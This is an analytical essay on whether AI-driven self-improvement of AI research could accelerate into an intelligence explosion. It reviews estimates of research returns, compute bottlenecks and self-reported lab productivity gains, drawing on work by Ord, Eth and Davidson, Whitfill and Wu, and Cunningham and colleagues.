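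Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence of explosive growth than they seem. Ord gives the example of an ability, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would reach about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and 3 trillion times after two, but it would be finite at every date.

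Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. If A follows the series 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, with one round a year, its average doubling time falls from 365 days in the first round to 230, 130 and 67, and it keeps falling towards zero. Someone who plotted these figures might predict a singularity, although the rounds never get shorter and A never becomes infinite. For a singularity, the generation time itself has to fall, so Ord suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

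Evidence of acceleration already exists. *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 post by an OpenAI employee, quotes a METR estimate that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The post adds that some sceptics attribute the acceleration to spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. One doubling of the rate could be the early part of a singular curve, a temporary burst or a one-off speed-up.

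For this reason, Burtsev recommends measuring the feedback itself, by asking whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to achieve. Even that might mislead researchers if they measured one company at a time. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.5 at the other, which copies it. Each company's own reproduction number is below 1, but the reproduction number for the two together is 1.2.

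A loop can also be dangerous even if the shape of its growth doesn't change. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human research. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice and correct mistakes.

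## How strong the feedback is in AI research

A self-improvement loop speeds up if AI systems make research easier more quickly than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers have tried to estimate both effects from past data and from what AI companies report about their own work. The results lie close to the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, and reasonable changes in the assumptions move them across it.

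### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI systems could do every part of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. All further progress would then have to come from software, which includes training methods, data, network designs and scaffolds.

Their toy model measures progress in papers. One artificial researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the one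 before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is twice as many papers per doubling, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers.

Eth and Davidson measure the strength of the feedback by how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. They call this number r, but it is not the exponent r in the growth equation, so "return to research" is a less confusing name. In Jones's model, the return equals λ/β, and both it and the exponent exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. The return is about 1.7 in the eight-month example and about 0.6 in the one that fizzles.

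Full automation would also bring an immediate jump in the amount of research. A company that has trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected this to become millions within a few years. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and roughly guessed that the extra labour might shorten this to a month or two. They admitted that the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of a human expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

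Later progress depends on the return. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still becomes about thirty times as efficient within a year, which Eth and Davidson compare to a year's total progress at the time, including gains from better and more numerous chips. If the return is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in under three months. In reality, the return would fall before then.

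The research group Epoch AI has estimated the return on research effort in several fields by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in effort. For computer vision, it measured effort by the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
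| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision estimate the most relevant. Its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this field might be below the threshold. They then raise the estimate by perhaps up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency figures largely leave out. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4, which falls to about 0.5 to 2 after they allow for the fixed supply of chips. These adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they affect the final range as much as the data do.

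Counting only researchers is also a problem, because the computing power used for experiments grew over the same years. Suppose software doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice and the computing power for experiments doubles four times. If only researchers count, the return is 1.5. If the two inputs count equally, research effort has doubled three times and the return is 1.

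### The lesson of Moore's law

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014, which Thorstad cites from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to sustain steady progress.

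To keep up the pace of Moore's law, companies increased their research effort eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. If chips doubled in density every two years, they went through about 21 doublings in the same period, for a return of about 5 doublings in density per doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson report similar returns for computing hardware, about 7 over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that these figures may be too high. So ideas in this field became much harder to find, but the return stayed far above 1. That would have been high enough for the loop to speed up if computers had been able to do all the research behind Moore's law by themselves, but the research also needed people, laboratories and factories, which did not double every two years.

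### Can more researchers replace experiments?

A fixed supply of chips limits experiments as well as the number of artificial researchers. A million researchers sharing the same few chips might discover little more than a thousand would. How serious this is depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and computing power, written σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits research progress.

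The following table uses economists' standard formula, with both inputs equally important and the computing power for experiments fixed at 1.

| Researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 250,000 |

If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the total effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that growth on fixed hardware can then be explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because it would let human researchers alone set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is again that the return to research exceeds 1.

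The estimate of σ is 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies bought so much more of it per employee that wages fell as a share of their research costs, which is what one would expect if computing power can easily replace labour.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with experiments in place of raw computing power. Researchers may need to test an idea on a model close in size to the best current ones, and those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. The companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which they would not have done if labour could easily have replaced them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible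 in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Both versions describe the same purchases, but they differ because one assumes an experiment of a given size stays equally useful, while the other assumes its usefulness depends on its size relative to the frontier. Spending data alone can't easily show which assumption is right.

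The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in this fraction would not matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In the second version, assuming a constant fraction means assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. The categories may not match, but this ratio of nine to one is far from the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

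Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Artificial researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and spend more time on prompts and scaffolds, which take little computing power to test.

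Whitfill and Wu answer the first two suggestions in their second version. Better algorithms increase the effective size of frontier models as much as they increase the effective computing power for research, so they don't raise the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run. If experiments at a thousandth of the size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but it gains this factor only once. To keep the loop accelerating, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller experiments, first at a millionth of the frontier's size and then at a billionth. The GPT-4 forecasts are no evidence that this is possible. More careful experiments and work on scaffolds don't depend on better extrapolation, but useful changes to a scaffold probably run out if the model stays the same.

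Eth and Davidson also raise a difficulty for their own view. Growing computing power regularly let researchers try algorithms at scales nobody had used before, where easy discoveries were still available. If hardware were fixed, researchers would have no new scales to try, so the return might fall faster than we would expect from the historical data.

People could also be a bottleneck for as long as AI can't do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let the same chips do more research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. Extra efficiency has little effect once human tasks take up most of the time, but a new capability that halves the human share doubles the greatest possible speed-up. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it doesn't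 address the objection that Whitfill and Wu examined.

### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues made a direct attempt in September 2026 to judge the strength of the present loop. Most of them are economists, and the lead author works at METR. They asked whether progress in AI would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

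- the return to research
- the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in AI capability
- the percentage increase in AI capability from a 1% increase in the efficiency of algorithms.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and treat each point as a fixed proportional gain. In past data, a tenfold increase in either training compute or algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about 15 points, so a threefold increase corresponds to about 7.

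They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Each tripling of efficiency then takes three times as much research as the last. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, each tripling must make research three times as productive. A tripling adds about 7 points to the index, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

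Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has added about 9% to productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, tripling efficiency makes research only about 1.9 times as productive. The product of the three quantities is about 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but could not keep it accelerating by itself. They call the calculation rough and say the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

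Ord showed that the choice of scale can decide whether growth looks explosive, but it does not affect this test. If index points were half as large, a tenfold gain in efficiency would be worth 30 points, and the threshold and the measured effect would both halve, to 7.5% and 4.5% per point.

However, the result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 times a year, for pretraining small models, to 10 times, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of about 6 times. The table repeats the calculation with each estimate except the one for small models, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

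| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At 6 times a year, the loop would be almost exactly at the threshold, and at 10 times it would be above it. The two lowest figures in the table cover only pretraining, while those of 3.5 and 10 times cover the whole process of building a model, which is an argument for using a higher figure. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this computing out because nobody outside the companies knows how much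 of their spending it represents.

### What the laboratories report

The 9% is the weakest number in the calculation, because most of the evidence for it comes from people judging their own work or companies describing themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures, all of them self-reported. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic gave a figure of roughly 4 times in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two Anthropic employees, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that the company's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Only this last figure is a count rather than an opinion, and more code does not necessarily mean better research.

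The strength of the loop depends on how much each further gain in capability adds, so a large total benefit from AI doesn't by itself show that the loop is strong. Suppose the index rose by eight points while AI went from useless to doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a gain of about 9% per point. If productivity had quadrupled instead, the gain would be about 17% per point, which is above the 15% threshold. The difference between the survey's highest figure and Anthropic's could therefore change whether the loop counts as strong.

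More productive engineers may also have to wait for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that companies divide their budgets sensibly between inputs, so each input's share of spending shows how much research effort depends on it. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, by one estimate. On that basis, doubling every researcher's productivity would raise total research effort by only about 26%.

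Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect of capability without asking anyone about productivity. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of a more capable AI researcher compared with extra copies of the existing one. Older studies imply that one more index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. Reaching the 15% threshold would then require spending half of the research budget on running AI researchers at the higher value, and all of it at the lower value. The estimated 9% would require a share of 30% to 60%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low. Either the reported productivity gains are too high, or the older studies, which they say are out of date, no longer describe current models.

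Tests of what AI can do by itself have had mixed results. According to the companies' system cards, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. In one study, reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another study found weaknesses in how AI chose what to work on and how it carried out the work.

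AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, is an example of a completed loop because it found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of normal progress. To sustain a loop, AI systems have to keep finding such improvements, and each has to make the next easier to find.

Companies could measure much of this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap alternative, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little gain from doubling the researchers alone but a large gain from doubling both, that would support the bottleneck objection. Their answers would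 be opinions, but informed by deciding every week which experiments to run.

### How long an acceleration could last

Even if the product of the three quantities rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much that process improves, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already runs calculations at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

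AI is most likely to make rapid progress on tasks where it can easily check results, such as making a model run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which systems get extremely good at optimising algorithms but their broader abilities improve much more slowly. This feedback loop could satisfy the condition for algorithms without producing an intelligence explosion in the usual sense.

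Other feedback loops could strengthen the main one. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. In 2026, Tom Davidson and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a network of such loops accelerates as a whole. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up. If research feedback contributes 0.6, the economic loops need to contribute just over 0.4 for the network to accelerate. Nobody has good estimates of their strength. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still fund much of their spending. The economic loops are also slower, and power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could limit them.

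For the same reason, the recent speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic does not prove that the loop sustains itself. To separate the effect of better AI tools from that of more chips, researchers would need to know how much progress the same people would have made with the same chips and older tools.

These estimates don't show how far an acceleration would go. Eth and Davidson expect the return to research to reach zero once software is as good as the hardware allows, so it would have to fall below 1 at some earlier point, after which progress would slow down. They argue that this point may be far above the first systems able to automate AI research, because training those systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses in growing up. That suggests a lot of room for more efficient learning, but doesn't show how much. The computer vision data come from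 image recognition programs built between 2012 and 2022, none of which could do research, so a return of 1.4 in that period is weak evidence about the return once AI takes over the work.
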